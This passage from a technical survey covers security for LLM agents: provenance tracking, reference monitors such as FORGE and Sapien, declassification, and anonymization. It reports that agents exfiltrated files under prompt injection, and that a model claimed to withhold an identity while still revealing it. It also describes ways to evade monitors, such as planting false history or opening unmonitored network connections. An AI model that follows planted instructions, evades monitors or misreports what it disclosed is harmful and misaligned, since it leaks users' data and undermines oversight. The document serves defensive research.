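Users could also set their own minimums, but the highest one would apply to every query on the table. If one user required at least 1,000 users per total, that would block every total covering fewer users, including those that contain none of that user's receipts. Summers and Wu leave out minimums that apply only to totals containing the user's own data, because checking such rules can become computationally intractable.

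The full version of the Private rule also exempts database administrators. In the worked example, the agent inherits its user's administrator role and passes the rule with a single user's receipt. A company that runs its agents with administrator rights would get no protection from this version.

### Joint use and alternative derivations

Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), in *Why and Where*, distinguished two kinds of provenance for database query results. Why-provenance is the source data that influenced whether a result exists, and where-provenance is the place its content came from. Suppose a query lists the names of staff with a receipt over 100. The where-provenance of "Ana" is the staff table, but its why-provenance also includes her receipt. A check that used only where-provenance would identify only a staff name, even though the list reveals something about Ana's spending.

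Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, showed that several ways of tracking database results are cases of one algebra. Each source row gets a symbol. A product means that the query used rows jointly, and a sum means that there was more than one way to derive the result. Suppose a statement follows from a secret row s and a public row p together, and also from a confidential row c and the same public row. Its provenance is

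s·p + c·p.

To turn this into a clearance level, *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011) orders the levels as public < confidential < secret < top secret. Joint use takes the higher level and alternatives take the lower:

min(max(secret, public), max(confidential, public)) = min(secret, confidential) = confidential.

Joining the labels of all three rows would have given "secret". The lower label is justified because deleting the secret row would not change the result, so someone cleared for confidential data could get the same statement by running the query on the rows they may read.

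With lists of readers, joint use takes the intersection and alternatives take the union, as in *On the Limitations of Provenance for Queries With Difference* (2011). Suppose Ana's company has publicly announced the job cut in Leeds. If a database derived the briefing's two facts, it could get them from the staff note and the web page, or from the announcement and the web page. Its readers would be

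({Ana, Ben} ∩ everyone) ∪ (everyone ∩ everyone) = everyone.

The algebra can also assign a level to each derivation separately. *Semiring Provenance for First-Order Model Checking* (2017) gives an example where everyone is allowed to know that a statement is true, but only people with top-secret clearance are allowed to know one of its proofs. In the Leeds case, Eve is allowed to read the two facts but shouldn't learn that a staff note confirms them.

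Summers and Wu explain that in totals, the plus sign can also join several rows that all contribute to one value. Taking the lower level would then be a mistake, because the total of a secret salary and a public salary would be marked public, and anyone could subtract the public salary to find the secret one. Their receipts rule avoids this by counting contributors and never computing a level.

The form of the expression can also vary, because a database may run the steps of a query in different orders. It might record t₁·s₁ + t₁·s₂ one time and t₁·(s₁ + s₂) another. The two are equal, but the first contains four symbols and the second three, so a rule that counted symbols could give different verdicts on the same query. Summers and Wu therefore multiply out each expression and apply their rules to the resulting list of products.

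The method also covers only queries whose existing results can't disappear when someone adds a row. It doesn't cover a list of staff who filed no receipts, because each name depends on that person having no receipt rows. Researchers have no generally accepted way to record the provenance of such a list.

### Why a model's summary has no such expression

A database can produce these expressions because its query language has a small set of operations, each with a known effect on the symbols. Matching rows from two tables multiplies their symbols, and merging two lists of results adds them. A language model has no such operations, so the safe expression for its summary of a secret, a confidential and a public document is s·c·p. This gives "secret", as the join does. In a 2017 talk reproduced in course slides from Northeastern DataLab, Tannen compared tracking only joint use to keeping a log.

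A second model could try to recover the missing alternatives by checking whether public documents support each sentence of the summary. But public support for a sentence doesn't mean the first model wrote it without using the private document.

Suppose two newspapers have published conflicting rumours, one that the Leeds office will lose a post in the spring and the other that York will. The agent has read both reports and the staff note, and it tells Eve that Leeds will lose a post. A public report fully supports that sentence, but if the agent chose the Leeds report because the note confirmed it, Eve has learned which rumour is true.

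The database rule doesn't have this problem, because a query returns every row that satisfies it. A query for reported job cuts would list both Leeds and York, with or without the staff note. But a model writes one of many possible summaries, and the note can affect which one it writes. Siddiqui and colleagues' method avoids the problem by regenerating the answer without the restricted documents.

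When checking for invented data, Data Flow Control also distinguishes data that supports an output from data used to produce it. A rule called Grounded requires the agent to derive every expense it enters from a receipt with the same identifier. DAPLab explains that the system blocks an expense whose values exactly match a real receipt if the query didn't derive the expense from that receipt. Summers and Wu contrast this with checks that test only whether a model's output is consistent with its inputs.

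### What earlier releases reveal

A total can include enough people and still expose one of them, if the recipient has seen an earlier total. Suppose Ana's agent publishes the mean salary of the Leeds team in February, when it has five members, and again in April, after Dan Holt has left. The means are 50,000 and 48,000. If nobody else's pay has changed, Dan's salary was

5 × 50,000 − 4 × 48,000 = 250,000 − 192,000 = 58,000.

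Both means meet the three-person minimum. A check on the April figure alone would not block it, because the problem comes from the February release. If the system had kept February's list of contributors, it could compare the two lists and find that they differ by one person.

Comparing releases in pairs can miss a disclosure. Suppose the agent releases three salary totals: 90,000 for A and B, 100,000 for A and C, and 110,000 for B and C. No two of these totals reveal anyone's salary, but with all three the recipient can work out that A earns (90,000 + 100,000 − 110,000) / 2 = 40,000. A complete check has to consider everything the recipient has already received, including figures from other agents.

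*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), an earlier paper on Data Flow Control, describes how a sequence of queries can break a policy even when no single query does. Summers and Wu's system still checks one query at a time. DAPLab lists a further case as future work, in which an agent might copy receipts into an intermediate table and build its expenses from that table, so the rules on receipts would need to apply to the copy too. Summers and Wu mention an older system, DataLawyer, whose policies can refer to the provenance of other queries, but queries take more than twice as long while it records provenance.

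Earlier answers are harder to check when they come from several agents. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in language-model agents, uses the term "composition" for a disclosure that emerges only when two or more responses are combined. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested this in 119 scenarios where each agent has one harmless table. One agent might link customer numbers to names, another might link them to purchases, and a third might hold insurance claims. An attacker who questions all three can work out that John, a customer with no diagnosed heart condition, has bought equipment to monitor his heart.

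When the agents reasoned only from their own tables, the attacker failed to learn the secret in 31% of scenarios with Qwen3-32B, 34% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 71% with GPT-5. With Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, harmless requests failed as often as attacks did, so there is no sign that these two models could distinguish a dangerous combination from a safe one.

Patil and colleagues then gave each agent a list of sensitive combinations, and later added a history of earlier questions. Adding the history raised GPT-5's blocking rate from 76% to 92%, but Gemini's rose only from 34% to 39%, and Qwen's fell from 36% to 30%. A record of earlier releases therefore didn't help much unless the model could work out what the answers revealed together.

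In the strongest shared defence, the agents pooled their histories and voted, and one vote was enough to block an answer. This stopped 87% to 90% of the attacks and let 66% to 70% of harmless requests succeed. Even without pooled histories, a single agent that voted several times stopped 81% to 97% of the attacks, but it let only 57% to 66% of harmless requests succeed. The attacker had a correct plan in every scenario. Real attackers would have to work out which questions to ask, so they would probably succeed less often.

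## Deciding on a tool call from the history behind it

Besides the labels and counting rules that restrict data, an application needs a rule that allows or blocks each proposed tool call. The call itself often doesn't contain enough information to decide. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) compares two banking runs with the same three calls: read the inbox, fetch past transactions, send money. Both end with a payment to a plausible account number. In the honest run, the inbox holds a supplier's invoice, and the agent pays an account that also appears among the past transactions. In the attacked run, the inbox holds a planted instruction, and the agent pays an account that appears only in that email.

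A send_email call to Eve has the same problem, because its two sentences about Leeds could also have come from a public announcement. Likewise, the April salary figure revealed Dan Holt's pay only because the agent had already published the February figure.

### A mark that can only rise

The simplest history rule keeps one value for the whole session. Microsoft's *Data Provenance Model for AI Agents*, part of the documentation for the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, describes a sensitivity mark with four levels: public, internal, confidential and restricted. When a tool returns data of level c, the toolkit updates the mark m to

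m ← max(m, c),

and nothing can lower it for the rest of the session. A company could then refuse every email to an outsider once the mark reaches "confidential".

This is a coarser version of the context label. Four levels can't record that Ben may read the staff note and Eve may not, and the mark doesn't identify the file that raised it. The documentation also describes linked records, each of which points to the one it came from, but lists that feature as planned.

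The idea that past reading should limit later access long predates AI agents. In 1989, David Brewer and Michael Nash described the Chinese Wall policy for consultants who advise competing firms. A new consultant may open any client's file. Once she has opened one bank's file, she may not open a rival bank's, but she may still open an oil company's. Ranking files by confidentiality can't express this rule, because the two banks' files are equally confidential. The policy also restricts writing, because she could otherwise copy the bank's figures into the oil company's file, where a colleague who advises the rival bank might read them.

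### Two branches of work in one session

Suppose that in one session Ana asks for a summary of the staff note for Ben and also asks to find out whether Eve needs a parking space on Tuesday. The application gives each request to a separate agent with its own conversation. If the first agent opens the note before the second writes to Eve, the session mark blocks the parking question, even though the second agent never received the note.

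An event graph can keep the two jobs separate. Its nodes are messages, tool calls and results, and its edges run from each event to later events that may depend on it. To check the email to Eve, a monitor follows the edges backwards from it. The monitor reaches the second agent's instructions and Ana's request but finds no path to the note, so it can allow the email. If the first agent had sent the second any message after opening the note, even "nothing here about parking", there would be a path between the note and the email.

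The advantage disappears when one agent does both jobs in one conversation, because a parking question it writes after opening the note has a path back to the note in the graph. The graph is then as restrictive as the context label.

### How FORGE decides

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built FORGE, a reference monitor that uses such a graph. A reference monitor is a program outside the model that checks every proposed action before it runs. FORGE orders events with a happens-before relation, which Leslie Lamport introduced for distributed computer systems in 1978. An event u happens before v, written u ≺ v, if a chain of the following steps leads from u to v:

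- The same agent, tool or user produces u and then v.
- An agent receives message u before it produces v.
- Tool call u produces result v, or a later event v uses result u.

Events without such a chain between them are concurrent, whatever order the log lists them in.

The policy is a set of rules in Datalog, a database query language made of if-then statements. One policy blocks emails that combine outside influence with private data:

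- Tainted(e) if UntrustedInput(e)
- Tainted(e) if DependsOn(e, d) and Tainted(d)
- HasSecret(e) if SensitiveInput(e)
- HasSecret(e) if DependsOn(e, d) and HasSecret(d)
- Deny(a) if ExternalSend(a) and Tainted(a) and HasSecret(a)

The second and fourth rules are recursive, so they can follow a chain of dependencies of any length. Evaluation always finishes, and for a fixed set of rules its running time grows only polynomially with the number of recorded facts.

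When an agent proposes a call, FORGE takes these steps:

1. It finds the message that led to the call and waits until the graph contains everything that message depends on.
2. It collects facts about the tool and its arguments, the authenticated user's identity and roles, and the events in the call's history.
3. It applies the rules until they produce no new facts.
4. It refuses the call if the rules produce Deny. Otherwise it allows the call if they produce Allow. If they produce neither, it follows a default that the operator has chosen.

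After a refusal, the agent receives an explanation and can try something else. With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor.

### Seven events and one missing edge

Palumbo and colleagues illustrate the rules with an agent summarising a vendor's document that contains a planted instruction. The agent then reads an internal file and tries to email someone outside. The table applies FORGE's principle that a model's output depends on everything in its conversation.

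| Event | What happens | Depends directly on | Tainted | Has secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | A system message configures the agent | – | No | No |
| v1 | The user asks for a summary | – | No | No |
| v2 | The agent requests the vendor's document | v0, v1 | No | No |
| v3 | The file system returns it, with the planted instruction | v2 | Yes | No |
| v4 | The agent requests an internal file | v0 to v3 | Yes | No |
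| v5 | The file system returns the internal file | v4 | Yes | Yes |
| v6 | The agent proposes an email to an outsider | v0 to v5 | Yes | Yes |

The marks start at v3, which is untrusted input, and v5, which is sensitive. The internal file is also tainted, because the planted instruction may have led the agent to request it. v6 is an external email with both marks, so the rules produce Deny and FORGE blocks it.

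Now suppose the agent proposes the email before the internal file, v5, has entered its conversation. The log may still list v5 ahead of v6, but the graph has no edge from v5 to v6. HasSecret no longer reaches the email, so the rules don't produce Deny, and a system that allows calls by default sends it. A system using a session mark would have refused the email, because the mark would have risen as soon as the file system returned the internal file.

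Removing the edge from v3 to v6 instead wouldn't change the decision. The email would still depend on v4, which depends on v3, so the recursive rule would mark it as tainted.

An attacker may still have asked for the allowed email, although it can't contain the secret. The rule also has the same gap as the earlier sample rule for Teams messages, because it blocks a call only if it finds both marks. It would let Ana's agent send Eve a summary of the trusted staff note alone.

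### Results on AgentDojo

For AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues wrote a more detailed policy and compared it with the information-flow policy from FIDES. They enforced both through FORGE, using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the agent. They ran the benchmark five times for each configuration, with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs each time. In the results shown in the table, the system also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, a simple defence that makes the agent less likely to follow planted text.

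| Added protection | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks scored as successful | Attacks with an actual effect | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 5.93 s |
| List of permitted tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 6.40 s |
| FORGE with FIDES's policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 10.18 s |
| FORGE with its own policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 7.70 s |

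AgentDojo scores one Slack attack as successful if the agent attempts the harmful calls, even if a monitor refuses them, so Palumbo and colleagues also counted how many attacks had an effect. With the repeated request, 12 of 4,745 attacks had an effect under FIDES's policy and 10 under FORGE's own. All 22 came from an attack that tries to make the agent recommend a particular hotel in its final answer, which involves no tool call that a monitor could refuse. The claim of equal security therefore holds for the attacks tested.

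Palumbo and colleagues report that their policy raised the median running time by about 6%, but the mean running time in the table rose by 30%. A minority of runs presumably became much slower, perhaps because the agent kept trying after a refusal.

### Where the extra completed tasks come from

Since both policies ran on the same event graph, the graph can't explain the 29-point difference in completed tasks. The difference comes from what the policies check. FIDES's policy refuses a consequential call whenever the agent has read something untrusted. FORGE's own policy checks where the individual arguments came from, using rules such as these:

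- **Destination.** If untrusted data may have influenced a message or payment, its destination must appear in the user's request or in records kept by the operator.
- **Type of action.** The user must have asked for that kind of effect, such as a deletion or a cancellation. The monitor checks only the original request, so a planted email can't supply the consent.
- **Target.** The user must have named the item affected, or given a criterion that selects it.

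The target rule can require the monitor to repeat part of the agent's work. If the user says "delete the largest file", the right file's identifier comes from the same list as all the others, so the monitor has to find the largest file itself and compare it with the agent's choice. The first version of the rule had two loopholes. After deleting the largest file, the agent could fetch the list again and delete the next one. A search that returned only the attacker's chosen file also made that file the largest in its list. The final version refuses the call if the largest file in any list in the history is different from the agent's choice.

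These rules let an agent read an untrusted web page and then write to an address the user supplied. FIDES's policy would refuse that write. Of the 485 ordinary runs, 287 had at least one call refused under FIDES's policy and 151 under FORGE's. Agents rarely finished the task after a refusal under either policy, so the drop in runs with refusals is enough to account for the gain.

The baseline is also weaker than FIDES itself. Palumbo and colleagues used FIDES's policy with AgentDojo's ordinary agent, which reads every tool result. The full FIDES system hides untrusted results in variables, so the policy has fewer calls to refuse. In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, FIDES completed about 50% of ordinary tasks with its checks on. FORGE's own policy completed 57.3% without the repeated request. The experiments differ in other ways, but FORGE's advantage over full FIDES is probably closer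 to 7 points than 29.

The agent could complete the extra tasks, but Ana would lose some protection. She told the agent to email Eve, so the policy would accept both the destination and the type of action. None of the email rules printed in the paper checks which sources the body came from, so the policy would let the merged summary through. The simpler rule about taint and secrets would refuse it. AgentDojo doesn't show this trade-off because its attacks are meant to make the agent do something the user didn't ask for.

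### Order and approval in other settings

Some policies must check that one event depended on another. For a coding agent in VS Code, Palumbo and colleagues wrote a rule that blocks the agent from publishing its code until security scanners have passed every edit. A scan counts only if it depends on the edit, so scanning first and changing the code afterwards doesn't satisfy the rule. In a demonstration, the agent wrote a search feature with a flaw that would let an attacker run database commands. The ordinary tests passed, but FORGE blocked publication until the agent had run the scanner and fixed the flaw.

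Another rule, for a five-agent system that looks for links between drugs and health problems, required a separate approval for each new session of the agent that queries the US Food and Drug Administration's database. A session-wide mark would have let one approval cover every later session, but the graph shows whether the approval is in the history of the agent making the query. Over 15 trials, the agents made 40 unapproved queries without FORGE and none with it. With FORGE, they still reached the correct answer in all 15 trials, though the mean time per trial rose from 59 to 67 seconds.

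FORGE can also help an agent do its job. On customer-service tasks for an airline, it raised the average success rate of three models from 74.7% to 81.5%, because an agent could correct its mistake after a tool call was refused. The gain came mainly from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse. On retail tasks, the average rose by only about one point.

The first prompt-injection test gives less support for using the graph. GPT-4.1 mini sent a top-secret file to an attacker in all five trials when its only protection was a warning in the prompt, and in none when the rule about taint and secrets was applied. But two versions of a much older policy, which does not use history, also stopped every leak by comparing the agent's assigned clearance with the security levels of the file and the recipient.

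### Policies written for each task

FORGE's policies are fixed before the agent gets a request. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model write a policy for each request. The model reads the request and the tool descriptions before the agent reads any outside data, so planted text can't influence the initial policy.

A Sapien policy describes the permitted sequences of calls and the values that may pass between them. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy requires the agent to list the invoices first, then allows one payment, which must go to Acme and match the invoice amount. A policy can also let the agent take steps in any order or repeat a step as often as necessary. If the request is "Do the tasks on my to-do list", Sapien leaves part of the policy blank and fills it in once the agent has fetched the list.

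Sapien tracks every way the calls so far could fit the policy. Suppose an agent has to forward an invoice and answer Bob's question, and each job begins with a search of the inbox. After two searches, it may be unclear which search belongs to which job, so Sapien keeps both possibilities. When the agent proposes to forward a message, Sapien checks which search returned the invoice and drops the other possibility.

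Tiffany and colleagues tested whether a policy permits any sequence of calls that reaches the attacker's goal, assuming that the attacker fully controls the agent and can fool every check that relies on a language model. Sapien blocked 93.2% to 95.2% of the 949 AgentDojo attacks, depending on the model that wrote the policy, compared with 82.7% to 86.8% for a simple list of permitted tools. FORGE's attack rates aren't comparable, because they come from an ordinary agent that often ignored the planted text.

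The gap between Sapien and a tool list was wider on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer office and software tasks. Tiffany and colleagues wrote attacks that mostly use the same tools as the user's task, such as changing a rejected job candidate's result to a strong recommendation. On a sample of 20 tasks, Sapien blocked 62.5% to 85% of these attacks, while the tool lists blocked 22.5% to 35%. A list that permits writing to a file can't distinguish the right contents from the wrong ones. AgentDojo therefore makes tool lists look more effective than they would be against an attacker who uses only the tools a task needs.

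On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than unprotected agents. The bigger drawback was that an average task took 66 to 144 seconds instead of 12 to 62, mostly because the model had to write the policy.

About 82% of the AgentDojo attacks that got through depended on the meaning of text, such as the contents of a message. Sapien can use a language model to check whether an email is a faithful summary, but Eve shouldn't receive even a faithful summary of the staff note. Because Sapien doesn't use labels for confidential data, its policy for Ana's request could permit the leak. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that rules about disclosure, such as CaMeL's, could be added alongside it.

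### Rules about the past and elapsed time

Temporal logic offers a more general way to refer to earlier events. Kekatos and colleagues express the rule that would separate the two banking runs as

□ ∀p (transfer(p) → ♦ known_payee(p)).

The symbol □ means "always" and ♦ means "at some time in the past". A transfer to p is allowed only if p has already appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. The logic can also set time limits. For example, if consent to an export lasts 24 hours, the rule allows an export 12 hours after consent but blocks one after 48 hours.

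Kekatos and colleagues applied such rules to recorded runs rather than a live agent. On AgentDojo's banking runs with GPT-4o, a rule that flagged every payment caught 79.2% of successful attacks but also flagged 44% of harmless runs. The payee rule caught 70.0% of the attacks and flagged 24% of the harmless runs. That is an improvement, but there were only 25 harmless runs, so the number flagged fell from 11 to 6.

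Five general rules, such as "no deletion without prior approval", did less well. They flagged 70.1% of successful AgentDojo attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. On STAC, a collection of 483 attacks built from calls that each look harmless, they flagged 71.8%. AgentDojo's user sends a single message at the start and cannot approve anything later, so the runs contain no approvals, and a rule that required one flagged every action of the relevant type, as a keyword blocklist would. The runs also have no timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to test the time limits.

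An attacker can get around the payee rule by planting false history. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to the recorded data, formatted like an entry in a list of known payees. This reversed the verdict in 94% of the banking runs that the rule had flagged, and in 99% of those flagged by a similar rule about email recipients. They then changed the rules to accept a name only from the answer to a lookup the agent had actually made. None of the planted lines worked after that, and the rules still caught the same number of attacks. An attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup could still supply a false payee.

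### When a fact in the history is uncertain

Some rules depend on facts that no program can establish with certainty. In one of Palumbo and colleagues' case studies, a manager's agent asks whether a coworker is free, and a language model checks that the answer doesn't mention medical appointments or family events. FORGE has to treat the model's verdict as simply true or false.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) keeps the probabilities instead. In its example, an agent wants to send text to an outside service after receiving two messages. A classifier gives a probability of 0.45 that the first message contains protected information and 0.25 that the second does. With a threshold of 0.50 for each message, both pass and the monitor allows the call. But the decision should depend on the probability that at least one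 of them contains protected information.

If the two possibilities were independent, the probability would be 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 0.59. If they may be dependent, it could be anywhere from 0.45, if the second message is sensitive only when the first is, to 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70, if at most one of them is. Solko-Breslin and colleagues compare the highest possible value with the threshold, so their monitor refuses the call. For longer histories, finding the exact maximum takes too much computation, so they calculate an upper bound, which may be higher than the true maximum.

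This caution leads to a numerical form of label creep. Suppose a redaction tool made no mistakes in 100 trials. The paper's formula puts its failure rate at up to 3%, with 95% confidence. If an agent uses the tool on 20 documents and emails the results outside, the bound on the chance of at least one failure is nearly 60%, so a monitor with a 50% threshold blocks the email. If the failures were known to be independent, the bound would be 45% and the monitor would allow the email. The decision therefore depends on whether someone can justify assuming independence.

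Solko-Breslin and colleagues report a better balance between security and task completion than earlier methods on benchmarks for command-line agents. Their guarantee assumes that an attacker can't change how often the classifiers and redaction tools fail. That is a strong assumption for an agent that reads documents from strangers, who can word them to mislead a classifier.

### Where history rules go wrong

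An edge in FORGE's graph means only that one event may have influenced another, so the taint-and-secret rule suffers from label creep in long conversations. The influence estimates described earlier could remove some edges, but wrongly removing an edge might hide a leak.

A missing edge in the graph is more dangerous than an unnecessary one. FORGE's guarantee holds only if the monitor intercepts every relevant action and the graph includes every relevant dependence. Palumbo and colleagues say that code that opens its own network connection can bypass the monitor, and that a tool that starts several tasks at once may produce events too late to be added to the graph before a decision. A refusal also gives the agent information, so a monitor should record it as an event that can influence later calls, as Chinaei (2026) proposes in *Causality Laundering*.

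The policy can be wrong even when the graph is complete. In one AgentDojo attack, the planted text was an instruction to book the most expensive hotel in Paris on dates the user had also requested. FORGE's rules didn't check the user's conditions on price and rating, and without the repeated request the agent made the booking in three runs. One of Sapien's automatically written policies blocked legitimate work because it looked for "London Luxury Hotel" when the name in the database was "London Luxury". Another used the wrong name for an argument and left the real one unrestricted.

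Testing a policy on recorded runs can miss such errors. Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate an airline's written rules into Datalog five times. The same model then judged every recorded decision against the written rules, and they revised each version until it agreed with those verdicts or they had attributed any disagreement to a mistake by the judge. This comparison would not reveal a rule that the model misread the same way both times. On 15 new trials, two versions succeeded every time, but the worst succeeded in only 10.

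That version blocked every trial of one cancellation task. It required a reason covered by travel insurance for every cancellation, although the airline required one only from customers relying on their insurance. All three cancellations attempted in the recorded runs broke the rules, so a policy that refused every cancellation would have passed the test.

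## When a restriction may be lifted from a summary

A label records where a text came from, so it stays on a summary even if the summary contains nothing private. For example, suppose an agent writes the release note "Improved login security" from an engineering log about the secret Titan project. The log's restriction still applies to the note, and the agent can't rewrite the note without the log because the log is its only source. To let customers read the note, the system needs a deliberate way to lift the restriction.

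### Declassification and endorsement

Declassification lifts a confidentiality restriction, and endorsement accepts untrusted data as trusted. The merged summary about Leeds has the label (untrusted, {Ana, Ben}). Declassifying it for Eve would change the label to (untrusted, {Ana, Ben, Eve}), and endorsing it would change it to (trusted, {Ana, Ben}). In FIDES, where the planner's own context can stay trusted, a company that enforced both the reader policy and the action policy would have to make both changes before the agent could email the summary to Eve.

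*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs and supervises agents, cites an older way of sorting release rules by what may be released, who may release it, where and when. For example, a rule might let Ana (who) release the month a post ends (what) through the email tool (where), once Dan Holt has told his team (when).

An attacker may try to exploit any such rule. The usual safeguard is robust declassification. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) explains that under this safeguard, attackers can influence neither the decision to disclose nor the choice of what to disclose. Suppose Ana tells her agent to give Eve one useful fact from the staff files, and the Leeds web page contains a planted instruction to choose a fact about job losses. The disclosure isn't robust because the attacker chose the fact, even though Ana made the decision to disclose.

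*Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) defines the same property by comparing attacks. If an attacker can't learn a secret with one attack, no other attack may reveal it. Here, the attacks are the different texts someone could put on the Leeds page. The basic loop with the action policy passes this test because it marks the page as untrusted, whatever its contents, and refuses the email every time.

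Endorsement can undo this protection. Suppose the company runs every web page through a classifier that looks for planted instructions, and endorses the pages that pass. The classifier catches a crude instruction but misses a subtler one, so the attacker's wording now determines whether the secret leaks. Costa and colleagues mention upgrading documents this way as an option, but warn that relying on probabilistic detectors can weaken the guarantees.

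### Answers with few possible values

A system can limit a release by limiting the form of the answer. FIDES pairs each security label ℓ with a type μ, and orders the types by how much information they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string.

When the planner sends a query to the isolated model, it also specifies the type of answer, and constrained decoding prevents the model from generating any other type. An answer with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits, so a yes/no answer carries at most 1 bit and a choice among three options at most about 1.58 bits. Free text has no fixed bound.

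A policy can use the type to make the kind of exception the earlier calendar task needs. Costa and colleagues reason that a Boolean is unlikely to carry a working prompt injection.

The exception is weak if it applies to each answer separately. Suppose an agent answers yes/no questions about Dan's salary, and each question halves the remaining range. Twenty answers can distinguish 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 values, enough to find any salary up to about a million pounds to the nearest pound. The type label doesn't track how much the answers reveal together, because bool ⊔ bool = bool, so the twentieth answer gets the same label as the first.

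A monitor would also have to keep a running total of the bits released. With a budget of 5 bits, it could release five yes/no answers, or three choices among three options (about 4.75 bits), and then refuse further requests. The total would have to carry over to later runs, or the same person could ask the remaining questions the next day.

However, the number of bits in an answer doesn't measure the harm it can do. The answer to "Is Dan Holt leaving?" is one bit, and it reveals the whole secret. One bit can also compromise integrity. Suppose an agent has prepared a payment of £40,000 to a supplier and asks the isolated model whether the supplier's email confirms delivery. A dishonest supplier can turn "no" into "yes" with a false statement, without planting an instruction. The limit stops the supplier from changing the amount or the account, but not from getting paid for goods that never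 arrived. A sensible policy would therefore let one untrusted bit trigger a calendar event, but not a payment.

There is little evidence on how well typed answers work in practice. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the planner they tested because most AgentDojo tasks don't need it, so the FIDES results reported earlier don't measure its effect.

### Rewriting to remove private facts

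Many summaries can't be reduced to a yes/no answer. A company might have a model rewrite such a summary without the private facts, but clues can remain. Suppose Eve receives a rewritten briefing that includes the line "From March, please send questions about Leeds to Ben." If she has always sent those questions to Dan, she can guess that he is leaving, even though the briefing doesn't mention it.

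In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a recipient can make such guesses. They gave an assistant 27 everyday facts about an invented person and three records pointing to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, pregnancy or financial distress. The assistant then answered a routine message, such as one about a hotel booking, that didn't require those records. A second model tried to guess the attribute from only the message and the reply. To allow for lucky guesses, Huang and colleagues subtracted the second model's success rate when the assistant had never had the records.

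The table shows the results when the assistant's prompt told it to protect privacy.

| Assistant | Attribute named in a reply | Attribute among three guesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

A case counted as a leak if any of five replies revealed the attribute, so the rate for a single email would be lower. The clues weren't necessary for the task. With GPT-6.1-Sol, the privacy prompt cut successful guesses from 40.8% to 25.2%, while the share of replies that met all the user's stated needs fell only from 95.1% to 94.8%. In a typical clue, the assistant requested a hotel fridge for medical supplies when it could have just asked whether the room had a fridge.

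These assistants were writing new replies, whereas Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested ways of rewriting existing text. They started with 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had published without names and kept the 53 for which a web-search agent had found verifiable evidence of who was speaking. They rewrote these by several methods and had three models with web search try to identify the speakers again. They also measured how many pairs of facts another model could still recover, where each pair had one fact about the speaker and one about what the speaker said.

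| Method | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Fact pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names, dates and similar items | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, minimal instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting against a model that guesses attributes | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with clues chosen for each interview | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

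AURA, a method proposed by Li and colleagues, has a web-search agent list the details that could identify the speaker. It then blanks out the revealing passages, generates several replacements, and chooses among them mainly by how little another model can infer from the result. AURA clearly beat the single rewrites on privacy, but Li and colleagues state that it offers no formal guarantee. Random word replacement offers one called differential privacy, which limits how much the output can depend on any one original word, but at the strictest setting this method left nothing useful in the text.

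The detailed instructions did worse than the minimal ones, probably because they also specified what to preserve. A company that asks for a "useful but safe" summary may get the same result. The 53 interviews were chosen because their speakers could be found, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary documents. But Ana's case is harder in one respect, because Eve works with the Leeds office and knows things that a web search wouldn't find.

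In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) ran a larger test with 822 synthetic interviews based on real people, so they knew who was behind each one. They tried the defences on 143 interviews in which at least one attacker had already identified the person. Masking named items cut the average success rate of 12 attackers from 75.1% to 62.0%, and paraphrasing the masked text cut it to 45.9%. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, still identified 85.3% of the speakers after masking and 65.0% after paraphrasing. The people behind the interviews had all described themselves publicly on Reddit, which made them easier to find than most people.

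### When a model declares its own summary safe

After rewriting, a system might ask the model whether the summary is now safe. The model computes its answer from the private note and perhaps from an attacker's text, so under the tracker's own rule the answer should have the label (untrusted, {Ana, Ben}). A system that acts on the answer therefore endorses one untrusted bit, which can release a text of any length.

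The model may also make mistakes when no one is attacking it. Wen and Li added an instruction not to identify anyone, and the model withheld the name in 989 of 1,716 runs. In 58% of those 989 runs, the answer still included the person's distinguishing details. In one answer, the model marked the identity as withheld for privacy, then described a research fellow in biochemical engineering and named two institutions.

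A separate judge avoids some of these problems. FlowSeal's isolated model doesn't read the agent's conversation, so instructions planted there can't reach it directly, though they can still reach it through the proposed output.

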